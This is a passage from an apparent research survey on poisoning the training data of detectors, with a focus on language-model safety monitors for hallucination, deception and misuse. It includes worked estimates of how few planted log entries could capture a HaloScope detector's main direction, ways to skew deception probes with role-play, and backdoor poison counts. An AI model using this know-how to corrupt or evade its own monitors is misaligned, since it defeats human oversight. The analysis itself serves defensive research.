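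Their replacement, ANTIDOTE, measures variation with medians, which a minority of extreme values cannot move far, and sets its alarm threshold in a similar way. Nelson's dissertation reports that after one week of poisoning by the attacker with local knowledge, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector. When the load grew by 2% a week, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50%. Faster growth worked for a few weeks and then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE discarded more and more of the junk. On clean data it did almost as well as the original.

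This comparison probably makes ANTIDOTE look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had designed the attacks to defeat the original detector. The whole-network attack, which damaged the original detector most, damaged ANTIDOTE least. Nelson thought no attack was likely to defeat ANTIDOTE completely, but left its worst-case performance as an open question.

### Malware detectors

Developers of malware detectors often get their training data from VirusTotal, a service that lets anyone submit files, scans them with more than 70 commercial antivirus engines, and keeps them. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) pointed out that such collections let attackers add to training data they could not otherwise reach.

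MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a possible case from 2020, which AVID (2023) and PromptRiskDB reproduce. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was 74 to 98% similar and they all had the same compile time, which suggested that a program had generated them from a single original. According to an early write-up, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as ransomware although most of them would not run.

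The write-up concludes that the samples poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to identify this family. Its evidence shows only that unusable files entered a shared collection and received a ransomware label, not that any model became less accurate or that the sender intended to make one less accurate. Nobody has published measurements of a model's accuracy before and after the files arrived.

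In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack by altering harmless Android apps so that, on average, about 20 antivirus engines flagged each one as malicious. The apps still behaved harmlessly, and the alterations did not affect the features that the machine-learning detectors used. A detector trained on these apps was therefore given the features of ordinary harmless software with a "malicious" label. The attacker never edited the labels but could predict how the automatic labellers would assign them.

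In experiments with 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training set reduced the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allowed few false alarms. A targeted version poisoned only 0.015% of the training data, or about six apps in 40,000, and made a detector flag one chosen harmless app without changing the detector's overall accuracy. Lan and colleagues tried to remove the poisoned apps with existing defences, but these could reduce accuracy more than a working product could tolerate. Their attack affects detectors trained on VirusTotal's labels and does not assume that the antivirus engines themselves learn from submissions.

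### Chatbots that learn from conversation

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it abusive language, it began to produce such language itself, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it. The incident clearly shows the danger of learning from input that anyone can supply, but it provides little technical information about how training on hostile conversations changes a model or how many it takes to do so.

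Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023). They used two small chatbots: DD-BART, which they built from a general language model and a set of everyday dialogues, and BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on carefully chosen conversations. Each chatbot held 24,000 conversations with other chatbots that played the users, then trained on the users' side of a random half of the material. In some conversations, the user was a hostile program that wrote abusive replies. The table gives the share of the retrained chatbots' replies that were toxic under the most effective of three attack methods in each case.

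| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, harmless message | DD-BART, toxic message | BlenderBot, harmless message | BlenderBot, toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 38% | 2.7% | 32% |
| 30% | 22% | 61% | 7.6% | 43% |

With 1% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART answered one toxic message in seven with abuse, but a developer who tested it only with polite messages would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers also planted backdoors. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of messages that contained the trigger and 1.3% of those that didn't. The same attack on BlenderBot produced toxic replies to only 6.5% of messages with the trigger, but this rose to 71% when the attacker used more repetitive abuse, which is also easier for a developer to detect.

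Filtering the training data worked well until the attacker adapted to it. With 30% of conversations poisoned, 61% of DD-BART's replies to toxic messages were toxic. Screening the data with a toxicity classifier cut that to 6%, but it rose to 37% when the attacker reworded the abuse to get past classifiers of this kind. The attacker practised on a different filter and did not need access to the developer's.

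These experiments are probably more useful for understanding how such attacks work than for predicting the rates to expect in practice. The users were simulated, both chatbots were far smaller than current models, and the study did not cover defences that look for suspicious accounts.

### What carries over to language-model monitors?

Correct labels also did not protect the detector in the attack on SpamBayes. The Android experiments closely resemble the use of an LLM judge to label logs, because a developer who does this relies on an automatic labeller whose verdicts an outsider may be able to predict.

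The network experiments suggest that developers should compare each new monitor with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. Suppose a developer accepts any update that scores no more than 5 points below the last release on a test. Five updates that each lose 4 points would all pass, and the monitor would end up 20 points worse. A patient attacker could exploit the same weakness in Bursztein's side-by-side comparison. A golden dataset would reveal the decline if it covered the kind of case the attacker targets.

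How long poison lasts depends on how much old training data the developer keeps. The network detector learned from one week of traffic at a time, so it should largely recover once the junk traffic stops. In a system like Sangfor's, which keeps the examples from every earlier round, more clean data dilutes each new batch of poison, but the poison stays in the training set.

These percentages do not apply to a monitor built on a language model. SpamBayes scored each word separately, so the effect of an attack message could be calculated in advance. The network detector used measurements from a few dozen links. A classifier built on a language model responds to combinations of words and has already learned a great deal from earlier training, which could make it harder or easier to poison. BlenderBot's resistance suggests it could be harder. But Weeks and colleagues cite earlier work in which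 backdoors in text classifiers worked more than 99% of the time with 10% of the data poisoned, and a monitor is much closer to a classifier than to a chatbot.

Reject On Negative Impact would also be hard to use in its original form. Testing each of 100,000 candidate examples five times would require at least 500,000 training runs, which is feasible for a filter that counts words in 20 messages but not for a fine-tuned language model. A single example would also have a much smaller effect on a large training set, so the developer could not easily tell damage from chance variation. Testing all the examples from one account or one week together would require fewer training runs and make damage easier to detect, but the developer would have to discard good examples along with bad ones.

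Email filters and safety monitors also get their labels differently. Gmail's users can label a message directly, but most outsiders cannot label a safety monitor's training data, so an attack that relies on false labels is harder to repeat against a monitor. However, email users know whether they wanted a message, and their honest reports help correct the filter. Users of an AI system can likewise report a misuse monitor that wrongly blocks them. They are much less able to correct a hallucination or deception monitor, because someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it.

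## What could poisoned logs do to hallucination and deception detectors?

Interaction logs contain many hallucinations but few labels that identify them, so since 2024 researchers have developed hallucination detectors that infer labels for unlabelled replies from patterns across the whole log. Anyone who adds to the log can affect those patterns, so an attacker could influence the labels without having to mislead a reviewer.

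### How HaloScope learns without labels

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, proposed training a detector on the replies a deployed chatbot gives its users. They describe the log as a mixture:

P_unlabelled = (1 − π) · P_true + π · P_hal

P_true is the distribution of truthful replies, P_hal is the distribution of hallucinated ones, and π is the unknown share of replies that are hallucinated. This mixture follows Huber contamination, a statistical model in which a fixed share of the data comes from a second, unknown distribution. HaloScope has to estimate which distribution each reply came from.

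The developer first runs each question and its reply through the language model and records the activations at the last word or word fragment. These activations form a list, f, of usually several thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point representing the reply. The developer then subtracts the average of all the points, μ, from each one, so that the points are centred on zero.

Next, singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the cloud is most stretched. The first direction, v₁, is the one along which the points vary most. Each later direction v_j captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones, and its singular value σ_j measures how far the cloud stretches along it. HaloScope keeps the top k directions and gives each reply a score:

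ζ = (1/k) · Σ σ_j · ⟨f − μ, v_j⟩², summed over j = 1, …, k

The term in angle brackets is the reply's position along direction v_j. Because this term is squared, the score depends on the reply's distance from the centre but not on which side it falls. Du and colleagues expect truthful replies, which they assume are the majority, to cluster near the centre and hallucinations to lie farther out. HaloScope therefore labels replies that score above a threshold T as hallucinated and the rest as truthful. It then trains a small neural network on these pseudo-labels to serve as the detector. With the LLaMA model, the network outperformed the raw score on all four question sets in the study.

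One of these sets was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. HaloScope reached an AUROC of 78.64% on it, using the activations of LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The same kind of classifier trained with a label for every reply reached 81.04%, and the best earlier method in the comparison reached 67.95%.

These results come from simulated logs. Du and colleagues had the models answer benchmark questions and treated the answers as replies to users. On TruthfulQA this left 512 unlabelled replies for training. They also used 100 labelled validation items to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T, so the method still needs some labels. The results also vary by a few points for no obvious reason. AUROC was 75.50% with 500 training replies and 78.64% with 512, and a different random split of the questions gave 76.39%. The 2.4-point gap between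 HaloScope and the fully labelled classifier is no larger than this variation.

### Later detectors of the same kind

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same steps to detect malicious prompts sent to models that read both images and text. In the main tests, 0.5% of the training prompts were malicious. VLMGuard's average AUROC was 94.79% with one of the two models tested, compared with 89.40% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge.

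One of these training sets contained 1,275 harmless prompts and only six malicious ones. The projection score put 20 prompts above the threshold, and five of them were malicious. Although the other 15 were wrongly labelled "malicious", the final classifier reached an AUROC of 91.95%. Those 15 prompts probably had little in common, so the classifier had no consistent error to learn, but a poisoner would supply examples that share some feature.

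*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Truthfulness Separator Vector, a method that starts from a few labelled replies, 32 in the case of TruthfulQA. It learns one list of numbers and adds it to the model's activations while the model rereads a finished reply, which pushes truthful and hallucinated replies into two clusters. The method then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled replies, keeps the 128 it is most confident about and trains again. AUROC on TruthfulQA was 80.9% with the labelled replies alone and 84.2% after the second round, so a developer who left out the unlabelled log data would lose only about 3.3 points.

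The pseudo-labels have to match the proportions of truthful and hallucinated replies in the small labelled set. This is reasonable if the labelled replies are a random sample of the log. Suppose half of the labelled replies are hallucinated, but an attacker raises the hallucinated share of the log to 60%. The method must still label half of the log truthful, so at least a tenth of the pseudo-labels will be wrong. Keeping only the most confident pseudo-labels should remove many of these errors, though Park and colleagues did not test a deliberately skewed log.

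The table shows how much full labels help each of the three detectors. It cannot be used to rank them, because each row uses a different language model.

| Detector and test | Labelled items used | AUROC | AUROC with full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | 100 for choosing settings | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| VLMGuard, prompts from VLGuard and MSSBench | 100 for choosing settings | 90.5% | 88.1%, from a different classifier |
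| Truthfulness Separator Vector, TruthfulQA | 32 for training, 100 for validation | 84.2% | 85.5% |

HaloScope's performance also depends on the model. When Park and colleagues reran it on TruthfulQA, it scored 81.3% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 70.6% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Some newer work relies less on the log. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticises HaloScope for needing unlabelled data from the same distribution as the replies it will check, and uses prompts to generate training examples instead. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) has a language model judge each statement and derives the pseudo-label from the model's uncertainty. One user's entries then cannot change the label of another user's reply, although they can still influence the classifier. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a version of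 HaloScope that uses training labels to choose the number of directions, the threshold and which end of the score indicates hallucination. Poisoned entries would have less influence over those choices, but the developer would lose the original's main advantage of needing so few labels.

### Which assumptions could an attacker break?

HaloScope assumes that the replies in a log are independent draws from one mixture. Real logs already violate this, since a single template supplied 6% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M. Singular value decomposition weights every entry equally, so a thousand near-copies from one program influence the directions it finds as much as a thousand conversations with different people. An attacker with many accounts could deliberately produce the same effect.

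The method also assumes that most replies are truthful. Fang and colleagues show why this matters in their mathematical analysis of VLMGuard. Let π be the fraction of prompts that are malicious, and Δ the distance between the average malicious prompt and the average harmless one. After centring, the malicious average lies (1 − π)Δ from zero and the harmless average lies πΔ from zero. Subtracting the harmless average's squared distance from the malicious average's gives (1 − 2π)Δ², which is zero when half of the prompts are malicious and negative when more than half are. By this argument, an attacker who supplied most of a log could make the truthful replies look like the outliers.

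Few attackers could outnumber the honest users of a large service, but some might outnumber those of a small, specialised one. The assumption of an honest majority may also matter less in practice than in theory. When Fang and colleagues raised the malicious share of one training set to 90%, AUROC was still 95.78%. Their analysis does not explain this result, and the labelled validation items may have helped.

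Hallucinations must also lie farther from the centre than truthful replies. This condition can fail even without an attack, according to Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They plotted replies using the internal representations of a separate language model. Hallucinations that a model had written on request were separate from truthful replies, but those that arose naturally were mixed in with them. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 99.6 out of 100 on the requested hallucinations, but only 66 to 67 on two sets of natural ones. HaloScope uses the activations of the model that wrote the reply, which may separate hallucinations from truthful replies better.

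An attacker could exploit this assumption by adding truthful but very unusual replies, which HaloScope would tend to label as hallucinated. Fang and colleagues came close to testing this when they added 200 harmless prompts from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, to a training set of 1,281. By one statistical measure, these prompts differed more from the ordinary harmless ones (0.97) than the malicious prompts did (0.74). The classifier still gave other MMMU prompts low scores, which is reassuring because the additions made up 13.5% of the training data. But the researchers chose MMMU because it was unusual, whereas an attacker would choose examples for the damage they do.

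### Natural and chosen contamination

With an attacker, the log has a third part:

P_log = (1 − ε) · [(1 − π) · P_true + π · P_hal] + ε · Q

Here ε is the poisoning rate and Q is the distribution of the planted examples. P_hal depends on the language model and on what people ask it, and does not change in response to the detector. But the attacker can choose Q after reading the paper that describes the detector, and can place a few examples where they have the greatest effect.

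Huber's model allows the second distribution to take any form, so in principle it covers malicious data. But the guarantees for these detectors need further assumptions. Fang and colleagues' proof limits how widely each group can scatter, and its result is useful only if the top k directions capture most of the difference between malicious and harmless prompts. They measured this in three datasets. When 5% of prompts were malicious, the top three directions captured 89 to 94% of the difference in the two datasets with the clearest figures. At 0.5%, those directions captured only 56 to 65% across all three datasets. When attacks are rare, other sources of variation can already take up the top directions, and planted examples would add more variation.

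Discarding outliers, which does little harm in most statistical work, is also a poor defense here. HaloScope treats the extreme points as its examples of hallucination, so a filter that removed them would remove much of what the detector is supposed to learn.

### How few planted examples could capture the main direction?

Distant points strongly affect singular value decomposition. Suppose, for example, that activations vary in only two directions. The first separates truthful replies from hallucinations and has a variance of 4. The second reflects something unrelated to truth, such as the length of the reply, and has a variance of 1. With k = 1, HaloScope would use the first direction.

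An attacker now adds a share ε of examples that lie at distance D from the centre along the second direction and otherwise scatter like ordinary replies. Fang and colleagues show that the variance of a mixture is the scatter within its groups plus a term for the distance between them. The variance along the second direction therefore becomes

1 + ε(1 − ε)D²

The second direction ranks first when this exceeds 4, which happens when ε(1 − ε) is greater than 3/D². The table gives the smallest share that meets this condition, and how many examples that is in a set the size of HaloScope's for TruthfulQA and in a larger set.

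| Distance of planted points | Share needed | Out of 512 | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.9% | 72 | about 13,900 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 16 | about 3,100 |
| 20 | 0.76% | 4 | about 760 |
| 40 | 0.19% | 1 | about 190 |

Doubling the distance cuts the required share to about a quarter. Natural hallucinations have much less influence. If they made up 20% of the log, they would have to be 4.3 units from the truthful replies to raise the variance of the first direction from 1 to 4. At a distance of 20, the attacker can raise the variance of the second direction by the same amount with 0.76% of the data. If the developer clips distances, counting any point more than 5 units from the centre as 5 units away, the attacker needs about 14%. Clipping hardly affects ordinary replies, because few in this example are that far out.

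This calculation describes an invented case. Nobody seems to have published a test of such poisoning on HaloScope or a similar detector. Fang and colleagues tried three attacks on VLMGuard, but all of them changed prompts after training, and the attacker they describe cannot alter the language model or its training data. The closest experimental evidence comes from Rubinstein and colleagues, who found that junk traffic badly weakened network alarms that also relied on directions of greatest variance.

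A real detector would be harder to capture. Users write text and cannot set activations directly, so they may not be able to produce points at a distance of 20. The Truthfulness Separator Vector scales every reply's final activations to the same length, which rules out very distant points. HaloScope can also use more than one direction. If it used ten, an attacker would have to push ten useless directions ahead of the useful one. With planted points on both sides of the centre, this would take about 0.75% of the data per direction at a distance of 20, or 7.5% in total. With clipping at 5, each direction would take 12%, so capturing all ten would take more data than the log contains.

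The size of the service also matters, because this attack depends on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned examples. Hallucinations are common enough that a developer can sample ordinary traffic uniformly, so an attacker doesn't get the advantage they would have if the developer selected rare harmful conversations. On a service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day, poisoning 0.76% of them would take 19 million messages. A company with a few thousand logged conversations would be much easier to attack.

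But the variances in a real model may be much closer than 4 and 1. If the useful direction's variance were only 0.3 higher, an attacker could make the other direction's variance larger by planting 0.075% of the data at a distance of 20.

The developer would probably notice a complete takeover, because the pseudo-labels would have little to do with truth and AUROC on the 100 validation items would fall towards 50%. They could then switch to another layer or use more directions. A narrower attack would be harder to notice. Planted replies about one subject might leave the main direction unchanged but still score high enough for HaloScope to label them hallucinated. The detector could then learn to flag truthful replies on that subject, and 100 general questions would be unlikely to reveal the error.

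One result from Du and colleagues suggests a partial defence. They took the directions from replies to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and used them to score and label the TruthfulQA replies. AUROC was 76.26%, close to the 78.64% they got with TruthfulQA's own directions. A developer might therefore compute the directions from trusted questions and use the log only to train the final classifier. Planted examples could not change the directions, but they could still receive misleading labels.

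### How much harm does ordinary label noise do?

Developers who do label their replies still make mistakes. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, measured the effect of such mistakes with a benchmark of 3,224 replies by three language models to questions that came with source documents, some very long. A reply counts as hallucinated if it contradicts the documents or adds something they do not support. The task is hard for people too. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six opinions on a sentence.

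The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model as a detector, first on clean labels and then on four noisy versions of them. One took its labels from an LLM judge, two restored the opinions of annotators whom the majority had overruled, and the last flipped labels at random.

| Training labels | F1 on clean test labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.3 | 72.7% |
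| LLM judge | 64.3 | 70.1% |
| Overruled annotators | 63.8 | 69.8% |
| Overruled single labels | 63.2 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 63.1 | 73.2% |

Label noise lowered F1 by two to three points. The paper gives the noise level as 15% throughout, but it also reports that the LLM judge was right only 74.9% of the time, which implies about 25% noise. The judge's labels therefore contained the most errors, yet they lowered F1 the least. The experiment found no significant difference between the effects of random errors and errors concentrated on difficult replies, although the paper's introduction suggests that concentrated errors are worse. Detectors that used only a few labelled examples in a prompt were hardly affected.

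Noisy test labels caused a bigger problem. An LLM judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 69.2 against human labels and 92.9 against the other LLM judge's labels, presumably because the two judges made similar mistakes. A developer who used one judge to check another could mistake a mediocre detector for an excellent one. The same danger applies if a language model labels the validation items that HaloScope needs.

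The errors in this experiment were spread across many subjects, so correct labels on similar replies could partly offset them. The result therefore doesn't show that a detector can tolerate 15% poisoning. Suppose a training set of 2,000 replies includes 300 about one medicine. Random noise at 15% would produce 300 wrong labels in total, about 45 of them on the medicine. An attacker who also changed 300 labels could reverse every label on the medicine and leave the rest of the training set unchanged.

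### Does detection need labelled falsehoods?

A theoretical result helps explain why a few trusted labels matter so much. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) model the truth as an unknown set K of correct statements, drawn from a list of candidate sets. G is the set of statements the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector sees the true statements one at a time. It can also check whether a given statement is in G, and whether it is in any of the candidate sets. After each true statement, the detector must guess whether the language model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

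The researchers prove that a detector can do this only if it could also work out K from the true statements. Earlier work on learning languages from examples showed that working out K is impossible for most collections of candidates.

For example, suppose that K, the set of true statements, is either an infinite list or any finite part of it, and that the language model can produce the whole list. If the detector has seen a thousand true statements, the model hallucinates if those are the only true ones, but not if they are the start of the infinite list. An adversary can repeat the same thousand until the detector decides that the model hallucinates, then add a new statement from the list, and repeat this forever. Every statement on the list turns out to be true, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong answer.

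If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can solve the problem for every countable collection of candidates. It checks whether the language model would produce any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear with that label.

This is consistent with HaloScope's results. The theorem requires a detector's verdict on a model to be always correct after some point, while HaloScope only has to rank individual replies better than chance. HaloScope also uses the model's activations and 100 labelled items, neither of which the detector in the impossibility proof has.

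The procedure in the proof is fragile, however. If one true statement that the model can produce is labelled "false", the detector will permanently classify the model as hallucinating. A more tolerant procedure might survive a few such errors, but Karbasi and colleagues leave open the case of statements wrongly labelled false, and their analysis does not cover corrupted training data. Developers therefore have more reason to keep users from influencing the labelled falsehoods than any other part of the training data.

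### What does a deception label require?

To label a reply as deceptive, the labeller has to check the facts, find evidence of what the model took to be true when it replied, and know whether the user expected a true answer. The table shows four replies that a log might contain.

| Reply | Is the statement false? | Does the model represent it as false? | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong date by mistake | Yes | No | No |
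| The model plays a character who denies that the Earth is round | Yes | Probably | No |
| The model says it does not know an answer that it does know | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model picks true facts that leave a false impression | No | No | Yes |

Someone who reads only the transcript can usually recognise role-play but may not be able to tell an honest mistake from a lie. A detector that looks for statements the model represents as false would flag role-play and miss deception by selective use of true statements.

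Researchers avoid much of this difficulty by staging the deception themselves. A well-known early example is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which later work such as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight probes for truth, lies or deception. All are linear, the simplest kind of probe, and differ mainly in their training data.

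For one of these training sets, the developers asked the model to state a fact and then supplied the answer themselves, sometimes true and sometimes false. For another, they told the model in its general instructions to be either honest or deceptive. A third is nearly the same as an earlier training set, but its instructions use "dishonest" instead of "untruthful". The largest set contains 129,776 replies.

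Such labels are easy to produce and hard for outsiders to corrupt, because the developer knows which instruction or answer each example received. But a model that lies because it was told to is following instructions, and its activations may differ from those of a model that misleads its user without being told to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* concludes that several of the probes presented as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies.

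Liars' Bench, a later benchmark that labels replies as honest or lies, includes cases closer to real deception. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three of its settings. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. In the second, the model chooses a different answer when given a harmful purpose than it does under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Labels in the last two settings depend on comparing a reply with how the same model behaves or describes itself elsewhere.

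Even that study's purpose-built benchmark has data for all three settings for only one of its four model families, Llama. It has data for Gemma only in the third setting, and for Mistral and Qwen only in the first two. The study trains a separate probe for each model because activations differ between models. A developer who replaced a chatbot would probably have to run old conversations through the new model, and the old replies would not show what the new model represented as true.

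### Why are logs a poor source of deception labels?

A log normally records one reply to each prompt, not what the model would have said under neutral conditions. A developer could ask the model the same question again under neutral conditions and compare the two answers. This requires at least one extra run per conversation, and several if the model's answers vary. It would make poisoning harder, because users do not write the neutral version of the question and cannot see the answer to it. They could still choose questions the model answers inconsistently, so that an honest change of answer looks like a lie.

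Requested falsehoods are a bigger obstacle. People ask chatbots to write fiction, play characters, argue for positions they reject and invent wrong answers for quizzes. Suppose 2% of conversations contain such falsehoods and 0.01% contain a real attempt by the model to mislead. A pipeline that labelled every known falsehood as deceptive would collect 200 harmless examples for each deceptive one. The resulting probe would mostly learn to recognise fiction and raise false alarms whenever someone asked for a story.

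If the developer instead labels all requested falsehoods as honest, the probe may learn to ignore signs of lying in any conversation that resembles role-play. An attacker could push a probe in either direction just by asking for large amounts of fiction, without faking a label or writing anything a reviewer would object to. Nobody appears to have measured how much fiction this would take. Role-play is a known weakness of existing probes, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests all eight on a dataset of personas who contradict facts.

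The training sets described here come from staged conversations, so users have no direct way to poison them. They could gain one if developers labelled real traffic as honest to reduce false alarms, much as Kramár and colleagues labelled random traffic as harmless. Deceptive replies would be much harder to screen out of that traffic than requests for malware.

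## How many poisoned examples does it take to damage a misuse classifier?

Misuse is easier to label from a transcript than hallucination or deception, so developers have the most reason to train misuse classifiers on logs. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and that this number matters more than the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Until recently, researchers usually described attacks by their poisoning rate, as if a larger training set would need proportionally more poison.

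### A near-constant count

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them received 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, so in this group the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to teach the model to write gibberish when a trigger appeared. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

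With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100, it failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made little difference. This suggests that the similar results across model sizes weren't just due to larger models learning more from each example, which could have offset the dilution.

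The number of poisoned documents is a loose measure because documents differ in length. The poisoned ones here averaged 1,680 tokens, longer than many chat messages. Anthropic pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Fine-tuning is closer to how developers build monitors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, so that it would obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. This worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They summarised the GPT-3.5 results with a fitted formula,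 in which n is the size of the training set and m is the poison count:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^m)

According to this formula, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so applying this one to much larger training sets is unsafe.

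The count also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. With 1,000 training examples, poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and about 20 at a rate 16 times higher. A developer could therefore make poisoning somewhat harder by lowering the learning rate, but the model would probably also learn less from clean examples.

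Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish or switching languages, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. This caveat may be less reassuring for monitors than for chatbots, because a backdoored classifier only has to change one verdict from "harmful" to "harmless".

### Why broad damage takes a larger share

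A theorem from 1993 seems to contradict the near-constant count. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that has to keep both its false positive rate and its false negative rate below a target e. A share ε of its training examples comes from an adversary who knows the correct rule and can see the learner's internal state. They proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee the target, however much data it has, unless

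ε < e / (1 + e)

A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose that a share e of conversations concerns one chemical, and the learner does not yet know whether they are harmful. Correctly labeled examples arrive at a rate of (1 − ε)e, and the adversary adds examples with the opposite label at a rate of ε. At ε = e/(1 + e), the two rates are equal, so the learner sees equal evidence for both labels and can only guess. More data doesn't help, because both kinds of example grow in proportion.

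The table gives, for several targets, the poisoning rate at which the guarantee fails and the number of poisoned examples that rate represents in a training set of 100,000.

| Target error rate | Poisoning rate at which the guarantee fails | Poisoned examples out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 9,091 |
| 1% | 0.99% | 990 |
| 0.25% | 0.249% | 249 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 10 |

Later accounts differ on the exact limit. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the same formula, while *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives 2e/(1 + 2e), which is nearly twice as high for small target error rates. Under both formulas, the tolerable poisoning rate is roughly proportional to the error rate the developer will accept.

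The theorem is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results because a backdoor hardly changes the overall error rate. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, misjudging all of them raises a monitor's error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. The chemical example shows why the number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant. To mislead the learner about a common subject, the adversary has to match the honest examples on that subject, and their number grows with the training set. If no honest user ever writes the trigger, there are no honest examples to match, however large the training set becomes. Rare words were likewise the easiest to turn against the filter in the attack on SpamBayes.

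Attacks that target one subject or style of request probably fall between these two cases. For example, honest users also ask legal questions, and a larger log contains more of them. An attacker who wants the monitor to block legal questions may therefore need more poisoned examples as the log grows, but fewer than an attacker who wants to reduce the monitor's accuracy on all requests.

The limit assumes the strongest possible adversary, so a given attack may do less damage. Kearns and Li also proved that a learner can keep its error rates below e when the poisoning rate is below e/4, provided it chooses from a finite set of rules, has enough data and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. In principle, 1% poisoning need not cause error rates much above 4%. Random mistakes are far less harmful than mistakes chosen by an adversary. According to earlier work cited by Kearns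 and Li, a learner can succeed for some kinds of rule even when almost half of the labels are wrong at random.

An attacker who cares about only one conversation can do more damage with the same share of the data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyses an adversary who knows which item it wants the classifier to misjudge and chooses the poisoned examples accordingly. The lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee against this adversary is proportional to d · ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and d is the classifier's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a given type of classifier could label in every possible combination, so it is higher for more flexible classifiers. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations has a d of 4,001. At 0.1% poisoning, d · ε is about 4, but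 an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the result gives the developer no useful guarantee.

Hanneke and colleagues also cite a result showing that some learners can bring their error rate on ordinary data down towards zero, even under a targeted attack, if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. The near-constant count is therefore partly due to weaknesses in standard training methods. But this guarantee covers inputs that resemble the honest training data, and a conversation with an unusual trigger may not.

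For some simple models, one poisoned example is enough. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions a single example can plant a backdoor with high probability and little effect on the model's accuracy elsewhere. The attacker does not need to see any honest training examples. The result is relevant to monitors because most probes are linear models. However, the proof assumes that the attacker chooses the model's numerical inputs directly, while a user who writes text can only indirectly control the activations a probe reads. The researchers also did not study whether a developer's outlier checks would catch the example.

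### Are larger models easier to poison?

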